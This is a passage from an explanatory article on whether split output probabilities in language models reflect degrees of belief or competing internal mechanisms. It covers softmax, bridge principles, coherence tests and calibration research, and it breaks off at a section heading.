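# Split output probabilities in language models: degrees of belief or conflict between mechanisms

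## What are the rival readings of a split answer?

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible piece of text is to follow a given passage. Given a factual question, it assigns probabilities to possible answers, and a separate step picks one to display. Usually one answer gets nearly all the probability, but in a split answer, two or more incompatible answers each get a substantial share.

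In a hypothetical case, a model asked for the capital of Australia gives the correct answer, Canberra, a probability of 0.60 and Sydney 0.40. A large current model would probably put almost all the probability on Canberra, but the example is simple, and people also make the mistake of answering Sydney.

The 0.60 on Canberra may be a degree of belief, in which case the model is 60% sure of that answer. It may instead result from the network adding up the effects of two internal processes, one favouring Canberra and the other Sydney, with nothing in the model that amounts to being 60% sure. The difference also affects how to interpret the answers a user sees. A system that picks answers in proportion to their probabilities will print "Sydney" four times in ten, quite possibly with no sign of doubt. Each of those answers misreports the model's view if it considers Canberra likelier. If the model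 has no view, there is nothing to misreport, and the fault lies in the process that favours Sydney.

### From a question to a probability

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For the next position in the text the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw score that is higher for likelier tokens. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, write the probability of token *k*, with logit *x*ₖ, as

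$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them add up to 1. *T* is the temperature, which the user sets. Low temperatures magnify the differences between logits and high ones shrink them. If Canberra and Sydney were the only candidates and had probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 1, the same logits would give Canberra about 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.55 at temperature 2. The system then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

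The logits come from a vector called the residual stream. Each layer of the network computes the outputs of an attention block and an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) and adds both to this vector, as Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition of Mechanisms*. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits. An attention block consists of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A model may have thousands of heads, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out, and they may specialise during training. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, and much of the earlier research on factual recall located stored facts in these layers. Because the layers only add to the stream, one can ask how much each component contributed to the logits for Canberra and for Sydney.

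A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then adjusts the model, first on examples of good responses to instructions and often afterwards by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred responses. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains that pretraining pushes a model to match the distribution of the text, whereas reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the single best response. Only a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained distribution counters this. A 60–40 split may therefore not mean the same thing in a post-trained model as in a base model.

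### Credence, calibration and what counts as an answer

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that Canberra is the capital of Australia thinks it somewhat more likely than not. Keeling and Street take researchers who speak of a model's confidence to mean literally that the model has credences of the same kind that people have, and that these are real states that help explain what the model does. An output probability also lies between 0 and 1, but that alone does not make it a credence.

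Calibration, the match between the probabilities a model gives and how often it is right, is easier to measure. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of all the questions on which a model puts 70% on its top answer. If the model is calibrated, that answer is right on 70% of them. Calibration can't be judged from a single question, so although Canberra is the capital, a probability of 0.60 on that one question is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

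Another mismatch is that people hold credences in propositions, whereas softmax gives probabilities to tokens, and many strings of tokens express the same proposition. Asked for the capital of France, a model may answer with just the name or with a full sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many responses at temperature 1, have a second model reduce each to a short answer, and count the answers. This in effect adds up the probabilities of all the wordings that mean the same thing. But some wordings have no good place in such a count, such as "probably heads" as a prediction of a coin toss, an example Wagner and Abend raise.

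*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes three quantities: the probability of the next token, the probability of a complete continuation (calculated from its successive token probabilities), and the probability that the model writes out when asked for one. In the Australian example, 0.60 and 0.40 are the probabilities of the answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" at temperature 1, counting all wordings of each answer together. The same model might not write "60%" if asked how sure it is.

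### Belief, conflict or both

The credence reading holds that the model has learned a degree of belief of 0.60 in Canberra and 0.40 in Sydney as Australia's capital, and that its output distribution expresses those degrees of belief. Some recent work fits the idea that a single quantity can lie behind many outputs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's latent belief about each case from many of its responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive performance remains when it is inferred from one stated probability alone. Over 90% remains for the best models but much less for weak ones, whose inferred beliefs also fit their actions less well. However, the result concerns probabilities that models state in words, so a split in the output distribution could still have another source.

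According to the conflict reading, the model has no degree of belief about the capital. One mechanism, meaning a set of components that together do an identifiable job, recalls the capital and raises the logit for Canberra. Another promotes the city most often mentioned with Australia and raises the logit for Sydney. The final 60% reflects the relative strength of the two mechanisms, and neither of them encodes that probability.

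Researchers have found plausible candidates for the mechanism that pushes towards Canberra. In GPT-2 small, an early model with 117 million parameters, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies an attention head that can map the names of countries to their capitals. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) tests prompts that supply a different capital from the one the model memorised, and finds heads that consistently push towards one or the other. Ortu and colleagues, who named this phenomenon competition of mechanisms, gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts containing false statements, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and the model followed the false statement in 96% of them. These conflicts are all between memory and the prompt, though. In the Australian example, the prompt doesn't mention Sydney,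 so both pushes must come from what the model learned in training.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) come closer to that situation in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*. They tested 18 base models on the capitals of countries and American states, including 42 items where the rival answer was the most populous city, such as Chicago instead of Springfield for Illinois. At every layer they measured the log-odds of the two cities (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). In one mid-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, the big city led in the middle layers and the capital overtook it later. The smallest model, a version of GPT-2, favoured the big city throughout, and the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the capital throughout. A well-known rival evidently leaves traces inside some models, which makes the Sydney half of the story believable. But a change of lead between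 layers does not show that there are two separate mechanisms, since a single process might be refining a rough first guess.

A model may favour Sydney partly because the name often appears near "Australia" in the training text. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) distinguishes such co-occurrence from knowledge of the fact, and includes training sentences about capitals that place random other cities beside the correct one, so that proximity alone cannot give the answer. A similar effect occurs in tasks where a model must learn labels from examples in its prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that the final MLP layers push the output towards the most frequent label, against the heads that carry the correct one.

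Plain false memory is another possible source. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on contradictory texts, including invented biographies that gave the same person two different universities. These models looked as confident as models trained on only one version until the last few layers, where they became uncertain. The researchers suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that distinct circuits may hold the competing facts. A conflict can also arise without two competing memories. *Failure by Interference* (2025) traces mistakes in closing brackets to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones, which reliably promote the correct token across many contexts. On that account, the 0.40 on Sydney would come from a faulty mechanism that the recall of Canberra only partly outweighs.

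On the combined reading, the split comes from two mechanisms, but the model can still have a degree of belief. Keeling and Street observe that anyone who ascribes credences to both people and language models must allow that very different physical systems can realise the same mental state. If that is right, the balance between recalling the capital and favouring the famous city could be how the model realises a credence of 0.60 in Canberra. The balance would have to do what a credence does, such as shift with relevant evidence and guide the model's other answers about Australia. Otherwise the combined reading would not differ from the conflict reading.

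### A split that only mirrors the text

The probabilities might also reflect how often people give each answer, rather than uncertainty about Australia's capital. A base model learns to predict what people write. If six in ten of those who answer this question in its training text write Canberra and four in ten write Sydney, then 0.60 and 0.40 are the right predictions, even for a predictor with no uncertainty about which city is the capital. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) formalizes this by treating an ideal model's distribution as an average over speakers with different beliefs, with each kind of speaker weighted by how likely they are to have contributed to the text.

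Wagner and Abend illustrate the problem with a model that mirrors a population in which a tenth of people believe the Earth is flat. The model would assert this in about one conversation in ten, and they argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not. Text is also not a fair sample of what people believe, because writers leave out the obvious. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, which may be why language models in one study Wagner and Abend cite leaned towards describing bananas as green.

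This possibility overlaps with the three readings. It concerns where the proportions come from, whereas the conflict reading concerns how the network produces them, and a network could well reproduce writers' habits through competing mechanisms. It weakens the credence reading most, because even if 0.60 were a genuine degree of belief, it might be a belief about which word comes next rather than about which city is the capital.

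### What would tell them apart

If splits express beliefs that answer to evidence, the model should be calibrated, meaning that across all the questions on which its top answer gets 0.60, that answer should be right about 60% of the time. The conflict reading by itself gives no reason to expect this, because how often Sydney appears near Australia in text has little to do with how reliably the model recalls capitals. Training might still produce calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model that was 70% confident on questions it got right only 60% of the time could lower its training error by moving some probability to other answers, and that training should find such an easy improvement. A defender of the combined reading can use this to explain how the balance between mechanisms comes to carry information. A model that merely reproduced how often writers give each answer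 would look underconfident on questions where 60% of writers are right, because it would give the top answer 0.60 even though that answer is always correct.

Ablation, which removes or neutralises a component to see what changes, tests mechanisms more directly. On the conflict reading, removing whatever favours Sydney should raise Canberra's probability towards 1. The combined reading allows the same outcome, but the removal should also change the model's belief, and so its related answers. If the model stores its confidence as a single quantity, interfering with that quantity should shift many split answers at once, whatever cities or people they concern. A weak result will be hard to interpret. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) found clear signs of competition in Llama 3.1 8B, but switching off the main head behind the false answer, or boosting the two strongest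 heads behind the true one, only raised the share of factual answers from 15% to 22%. Many heads may contribute to each answer, or those may have been the wrong ones.

"What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" mean the same thing, so a credence about Australia should not depend on which one the user types. Keeling and Street note that models do give different probabilities to equivalent questions, though the size of the shifts matters. The conflict reading predicts such shifts, since each wording may activate the two mechanisms to a different degree. For example, a stray mention of harbours and beaches could favour Sydney without being evidence about the seat of government. If the split mirrors the text, the probabilities should instead follow the kind of text where each wording usually appears, with Sydney less likely after a phrase typical of encyclopaedias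 than after one typical of travel forums. The combined reading can allow some variation, as people's beliefs vary too, but its defenders still have to say how much a probability may move under irrelevant changes before it stops being a degree of belief.

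## When does an output probability count as a degree of belief?

Philosophers and economists understand credences in two ways. Mentalists think a credence is a real mental state that, together with desires, helps to cause behaviour. Behaviourists think it is a number an observer infers from choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, an observer can describe that person as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of credences, even if nothing in the person's head corresponds to those numbers.

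The difference matters for a split answer. Suppose a model bets and decides just as someone who is 60% sure the answer is Canberra would. A behaviourist would say that the model has a credence of 0.60, whatever mechanisms produce its choices, and on that view the conflict reading would be false. A mentalist would also require an internal state that functions as a credence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who measure the confidence of language models are mentalists in practice. These researchers collect stated confidence and repeated answers, not records of consistent choices, and they hope to learn how the model processes a question. Many also want honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person, a distinction that makes sense only if the model has some confidence to report.

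It is unsettled whether models have degrees of belief. Some of the better evidence comes from probes, small separate networks that researchers train to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Probes do better than chance, so the activations carry information about truth. But Keeling and Street point out that a probe would also succeed if the model had desires about statements and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like representation might be all-or-nothing, without degrees.

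### From the word "Yes" to a credence

Even if a model has credences, someone who wants to read them off its output needs a rule that leads from probabilities of tokens to credences in propositions. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle and examine three. All three start from a prompt, *s*ₓ, that asks the model to affirm or deny a statement *X*. The simple bridge principle equates the credence with the probability of one token:

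$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

Suppose a model is asked "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and assigns these probabilities to the next token: "Yes" 0.55, "yes" 0.10, "probably" 0.12, "No" 0.15 and "triangle" 0.08. The simple principle gives a credence of 0.55, the probability of "Yes". But capitalization can't affect how confident the model is, and "sure" or "absolutely" would affirm the statement just as well.

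The additive bridge principle therefore sums over the whole class of tokens that mean the same as "Yes":

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)$$

This gives 0.65. The trouble now is "triangle", which neither affirms nor denies anything. Because it takes up some of the probability, the affirmations and denials add up to only 0.80, whereas credences in a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The normalised bridge principle divides by that smaller total:

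$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

In the example, that is 0.65 divided by 0.80, or about 0.81. The argument for leaving out "triangle" is that it expresses no attitude to the statement, but the rule also leaves out "probably", which does express one.

Putting "probably" back seems difficult because there are then two scales, the probability of the word and the degree of confidence it conveys. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine them. Counting "probably" as a plain yes would give about 0.84, while treating it as a credence of 0.7 and taking a weighted average would give about 0.80. Those results are close, but the normalised rule can go badly wrong in extreme cases. If a model put 0.99 on "probably" and 0.01 on "Yes", the rule would assign it a credence of 1, although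 nearly every answer it gave would be hedged. The three principles also don't specify which of several equivalent wordings of the question to use.

The bridge principles concern yes-or-no questions, but the 0.60 on Canberra in the running example comes from asking the model to name the capital. Nothing in the way a model computes its output forces this probability to match the one it would give "yes" if asked whether Canberra is the capital.

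### Counting assent and leaving out hedges

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend what is in effect the normalised principle. Their Minimal Assent Connection ties the strength of a model's belief in a proposition *p* to how likely the model is to say yes when asked "Is it the case that *p*?" They sum the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, including whole phrases such as "I couldn't agree more", and call the total *as*(*p*). The corresponding total for ways of dissenting is *ds*(*p*). The credence is then

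$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

The Canberra example again gives 0.81. Dividing by the two totals removes nonsense and also evasions, such as a reply that an AI model cannot discuss the subject. In practice, Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" and "no", and they regard how good an approximation this is for a given model as an empirical question.

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies when measuring a model's credences. A speaker should say "I am certain" only if the speaker's credence is high, so it is worth testing whether a model's hedges match its credences. If the hedges were used to measure the credences, the two would match partly by definition. Hofweber and colleagues would split "I am quite sure that *p*" into an assertion of *p*, which counts as assent, and a remark about the speaker's state, which doesn't.

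This is a good reason to measure the two things separately, and it partly answers Keeling and Street, because the omission is no longer arbitrary. But an answer of just "probably" contains no plain assertion to count, and the model that almost always says "probably" is still measured as certain. One could instruct models to answer only yes or no, but Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to build that into the definition, because it would change the text the model is responding to and the definition would no longer cover every model in the same way. Their version also uses a single wording of the question without showing that this wording should take priority.

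Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of the definition. It captures only the beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that lies. It also assumes that the model has beliefs. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a base model serve to predict text, so a state that misrepresents the world but improves the predictions is not defective. They conclude that purely pretrained models generally have no beliefs, even if they represent the world. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can give the same states a new function, and so can training on text that people selected for its truth. A 60–40 split could therefore express a credence in a post-trained model but not in its base model.

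### Text, answers and events

Wagner and Abend come close to the opposite conclusion about where to look for degrees of belief. They distinguish three distributions that people easily confuse because they cover the same outcomes. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the first is how often "heads" follows a mention of the toss in text, which depends on both the coin and any habit writers have of writing "heads". The second is the distribution of best responses to a request for a prediction, which is "heads" every time. That response is right 70% of the time, while predicting heads on 70% of occasions and tails on 30% would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The third is the distribution of the event itself, 0.70 for heads and 0.30 for tails. A model trained to answer well should therefore put all its probability on "heads", even if it has correctly estimated the coin's bias.

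By the same reasoning, a model does best by answering Canberra with probability 1, whether its credence in Canberra is 0.60 or 0.95. A perfect answerer's output distribution would therefore show which city it favours but not how strongly. Real post-trained models stop short of probability 1, partly because training penalises them for straying from the pretrained distribution. A remaining 60–40 split could reflect the size of that penalty as much as anything the model has learned about Australia.

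Wagner and Abend say that two conditions must hold for the probability of an answer to match the probability of an event whose outcome nobody has seen yet. The model's estimate must be correct, and the model must pick its answers in proportion to that estimate. Violating the second condition can help a model answer correctly. They illustrate this with two models that give the same date of birth for someone, one flatly and the other with "not sure" added. The second is less confident, but both may produce that date every time, since neither has a better answer.

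This changes how to interpret the common finding that post-trained models assign their answers probabilities higher than the share of those answers that are right. Researchers usually call this overconfidence. Wagner and Abend call this interpretation a "category error", arguing that the probability of giving an answer was never supposed to equal its probability of being right. They recommend asking the model to write out its probabilities instead, because the accurate response to that request is the probability the model believes. They concede that models often do this badly, and that listing every option becomes impractical when answers are long. They think better training could fix these problems, whereas getting event probabilities from token probabilities would require different training data or a different training objective.

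According to Hofweber and colleagues, training for good answers is what gives a model beliefs. Such training also pushes token probabilities away from degrees of belief. If both arguments are right, the models most likely to have credences may be those whose token probabilities express them least well. However, both arguments describe ideal cases, and actual models may fall well short of them. A post-trained model's probabilities could still carry a good deal of information about how likely its answers are to be right, but the arguments show that this can't be taken for granted. Someone who claims that a particular number is a credence has to show that it fits with the model's other credences and guides its choices, as a credence would.

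### Do the probabilities fit together?

Credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues explain why coherence matters with an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. It uses the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that Canberra is the capital and 0.6 that it isn't scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever is true. Lowering both credences to 0.5 would give 0.50 either way. Joyce showed that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever is true. Anyone who aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent.

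Li, He and Li (2026, *Beyond Calibration*) tested this on token probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from August 2026. They used 160 items, some asking how two sentences are logically related and others asking what medical abstracts conclude. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item. For each label, they asked the model whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, giving 480 pairs of questions. They added up the probabilities of tokens that read "yes", did the same for "no", and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1, which is the normalised bridge principle restricted to two words.

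The sum of the two probabilities in a pair differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. The model favoured "no" for both questions in 196 of the 480 pairs, and "yes" for both in only four. The difference was largest for the label "entailment", which means that the first sentence guarantees the second. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.11 to this label applying and 0.42 to it not applying, for a total of only 0.53.

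Li and colleagues also had the same model write out its probabilities. These missed by 0.122, mostly in the other direction. The written pairs added up to slightly more than 1 on average, while the token pairs fell well short of 1. Because the two ways of reading the model disagree even about the direction of the error, part of the incoherence probably comes from the reading and not from any underlying judgement, which is also the researchers' interpretation. The token probability of a label also differed by 0.131 on average between a yes-or-no question and a multiple-choice question, so a model that names Canberra 60% of the time may not give "yes" a probability of 0.60 when asked to confirm it. The study covers only one language model of the ordinary kind, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and does not test how far harmless rewording would have moved the answers.

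Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, examined stated probabilities only, with a method that catches every kind of incoherence in a set of answers. A Dutch book is a collection of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book by betting at the odds they imply. Andrews and Sarkar calculate the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee:

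$$\ell_\infty(p) = \max_{\|b\|_1 \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model states for event *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the stake on that event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The stakes may add up to at most 1, and the bettor chooses them to maximize the profit in the worst outcome. That profit is also the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured on the event where the two differ most.

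In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return the next day would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the adjacent range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The third probability should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. A bettor who staked a third of a unit on each narrow range and a third against the wide one would be certain to gain about 0.011 units.

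The full test used 100 cases, each covering one stock on one day. The models received the previous 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 events about the next day, each in a separate session with no memory of the others. Among 15 models, the guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002067, for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, to 0.1994, for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

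Andrews and Sarkar then looked more closely at GPT-OSS-120B. Randomness explains little of its incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five passes. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt increased the incoherence, sometimes tenfold. One of the most damaging was the requester's uninformed gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The incoherence almost disappeared when the model gave all 14 probabilities in a single response. Andrews and Sarkar take this as a sign that models can be more coherent when something prompts them to reason across related events. The model might also have just chosen later numbers to add up with those already in its response.

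Softmax guarantees that the probabilities in a split answer sum to one, so their total is not evidence of coherence. Coherence across separate sessions is the harder and more informative test. Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of responses, which may not correspond to beliefs, and that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent.

### Do they guide choices?

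Credences should also affect decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests this in a way that suits the behaviourist account, by checking whether one number per case can predict everything a model says and does about that case. The researchers used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a survey experiment's result will go. For each case, each of nine models gave 16 responses in separate queries: one numerical probability, two rougher estimates on a five-point scale, and 13 decisions between two options.

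The number to infer is *z*, a supposed degree of belief between 0 and 1. For decision *j*, the probability that the model acts (by screening the patient, say) follows

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where the logit of a probability is its log-odds. *α*ⱼ sets how readily the model acts in that decision and *β*ⱼ how sharply its choice depends on the belief. Because *β*ⱼ is positive, a stronger belief must make action more likely. This restriction matters, since a flexible enough formula could squeeze almost any behaviour into one number.

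The researchers inferred *z* from a model's estimates and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

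They also presented the same decision in three equivalent ways. A bet that gains *r* points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't is worth taking when the credence in the event exceeds 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 2 that threshold is one third, so a model with a credence of 0.60 in Canberra should accept, for an expected gain of 0.8 points. The other versions stated the threshold outright, or said that missing a true case is *r* times as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models' thresholds changed with the framing, and were often higher when the decision was framed as a bet. These effects largely disappeared in the most capable models.

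This is the best evidence so far that some models act on something like a degree of belief. But it doesn't carry over directly to split answers, because it concerns written estimates and choices, and every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering. A split in the next-token distribution for "What is the capital of Australia?" exists before the model has written any reasoning. The number that makes the choices consistent could form during the reasoning.

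In a second experiment, two mid-range models each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then gave a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. This raises the question of whether the belief belongs to the model, meaning one fixed set of weights, or to the instance, meaning those weights together with the text of a particular conversation. Responses that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict those that followed another, so instances of a model have a good deal in common, but predictions were generally better within the same instance. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* leaves the question open. If the instance holds the belief, a model could give Canberra 0.60 when asked without any preceding reasoning, while an instance of it that has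 just recalled where the Australian parliament sits believes that answer to degree 0.95, without any contradiction.

The researchers accept that a sceptic could grant all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything. A mentalist would take this position until someone found the internal state responsible.

### Does incoherence favour the conflict reading?

If separate questions about Canberra and Sydney engage the two rival mechanisms to different degrees, the model's answers need not be consistent with each other. If the model instead stored a single credence and reported it faithfully, the answers would be consistent. Large inconsistencies are therefore evidence against this simple version of the credence reading.

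Incoherent output probabilities are weaker evidence for conflict, because credences can be incoherent too. Li and colleagues mention the psychological theory that people asked to judge three or more exhaustive possibilities separately give probabilities that add up to more than 1. Few would conclude from this that people have no degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues accordingly treat coherence as something that rationality requires of credences, and leave it out of their definition of a credence. They add that a language model could give both a statement and its negation more than 0.5 simply by having learned its training text well, because that text contradicts itself.

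If competition between rival answers caused the incoherence, one would expect it to be worst where the model is closest to undecided. The token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B did not show this pattern. The average error was 0.296 on labels where the model was close to undecided and 0.272 on those where it was most confident. The shortfall was largest on questions about a label not applying, whether they used the word "not" or asked if one of the other two labels applied. This looks like a general bias against answering yes to such questions. That bias would distort the readout of a genuine credence as much as that of a mere balance between competing mechanisms, so it can't show which of the two the probabilities reflect.

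Li and colleagues put the same questions to Jev, a commercial model that its developer, TypeSafe, trained to return probabilities instead of text. Its average error was only 0.064, and its errors did cluster where it was unsure, falling from 0.142 on the least confident pairs to 0.018 on the most confident. Conflict between mechanisms would produce that pattern, but so would a credence that is vague in hard cases. Because TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, outsiders cannot examine the model's mechanisms to determine which explanation is correct.

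Whether an incoherent output probability can still count as a degree of belief depends partly on the size of the incoherence. An error of 0.002, like that of GPT-OSS-120B, is easy to attribute to imperfect reporting of a definite degree of belief. An error of 0.2, like that of Mistral Small 3.2, could change the probability for Canberra from 0.60 to 0.40, so we couldn't tell from the output which city the model thinks is the capital.

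## What does good calibration show?

Good calibration is the usual reason for treating a model's output probabilities as confidence. But calibration describes the model's answers across a whole set of questions, and concluding that the model has a credence of 0.60 in one answer takes several more steps of argument.

### Measuring calibration

Let *c* be the probability a model gives its top answer. The model is confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if, for every value of *c*,

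$$\Pr(\text{top answer is right} \mid \text{its probability is } c) = c$$

Researchers check this with a reliability diagram. They sort the questions into bins by *c*, putting all those between 0.55 and 0.65 together, for example, and plot the share of right answers in each bin against the average probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin *b* by its number of questions *n*:

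$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

If a model is 60% confident on 200 of 1,000 questions and gets half of those right, and is perfectly calibrated on the other 800, its ECE is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

A model can have a low calibration error and know nothing. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question. It is perfectly calibrated because its guesses are right a quarter of the time. Confidence calibration also covers only the model's first choice. Suppose a model splits 60–40 between two cities on many questions, and its first choice is right 60% of the time. Its second choice could be right the other 40% of the time, or it could always be wrong because the correct answer is a third city. Even excellent confidence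 calibration therefore gives no information about the 0.40 on Sydney. Full calibration, a stricter property, covers every answer, but Nakkiran and colleagues consider it too strong to expect of language models.

The early results came from multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that the probabilities models assigned to those letters were often well calibrated, and more so in larger models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training on human feedback made the model's calibration worse.

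### Calibration of free answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the good results extend to questions without a list of options. They used models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, and up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets. GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level ones. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and SimpleQA was designed to be hard.

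Every prompt opened with five questions and their correct answers. The researchers asked for answers in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after a chain of thought (written step-by-step reasoning). They drew 50 responses to each question and grouped those that meant the same. They took the model's confidence to be the share of responses in the largest group, so 30 responses naming Canberra and 20 naming Sydney would give a confidence of 0.60. This estimate is rough because it uses only 50 responses, and a true 0.60 will often come out as 0.54 or 0.66.

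In over 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered without reasoning were well calibrated. On competition mathematics, for example, the base version of Qwen3-8B had calibration errors of 0.017 and 0.031 in the two direct styles, measured with a smoothed version of ECE that uses overlapping neighbourhoods instead of bins. Larger or more accurate base models were not better calibrated, unlike in the earlier multiple-choice tests.

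### Why training might produce calibration

Pretraining does not explicitly reward calibration of whole answers. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose starts from the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text. They consider simple adjustments that depend only on how confident the model is. Each one multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by the same factor, *e*^τ, and rescales, which changes the confidence from *c* to

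$$c' = \frac{c\,e^{\tau}}{c\,e^{\tau} + 1 - c}$$

In the earlier example of a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time, setting τ to −0.44 brings its confidence down to 60% and lowers its average loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Their result for imperfectly calibrated models implies that an adjustment can always lower the loss by at least 0.02 per question when the average miscalibration is 0.10, but the guaranteed reduction is only 0.0008 when it is 0.02. Training therefore puts strong pressure on a model to correct large errors and hardly any to correct small ones.

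A model writes one token at a time, however, so it has to start adjusting before the answer appears. The correct adjustment multiplies the probability of each candidate token by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

where *g* is the probability that a response continuing from that token will give the top answer. Suppose a response can open with "It's" or "The", and both openings lead to Canberra equally often. Then both get the same factor and their relative probabilities stay the same. If the response opens with "Canberra" itself, *g* is close to 1 and the whole adjustment applies. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute all this, provided the network already has *g* available at each step. At the start of a response, that means predicting its own distribution of answers from the question alone. It doesn't need to predict which answer is right.

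The rest is conjecture. Nobody has proved that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn, although an earlier theorem supports the idea for an idealised form of training. A network also may not easily learn everything that a small circuit can represent. And the theorems apply to the kind of text the model was trained on, so extending them to quiz and mathematics questions assumes that those questions are similar enough to that text.

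A testable implication of the conjecture is that a model should be well calibrated where it can easily predict its own answers. The researchers trained small adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's sampled answers from a GSM8K question alone. The models were well calibrated where the adapters predicted well. The adapters did badly on answers that followed a chain of thought and on the smallest model's full-sentence answers, and calibration was also poor in those cases.

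The adapter results show that a base model's own distribution of answers is easy to predict from its internal states. This somewhat supports the credence reading, which requires the model to carry information about how sure it is. The results don't show that the unmodified model uses this information, whether through neurons that adjust confidence or in some other way.

### After post-training and reasoning

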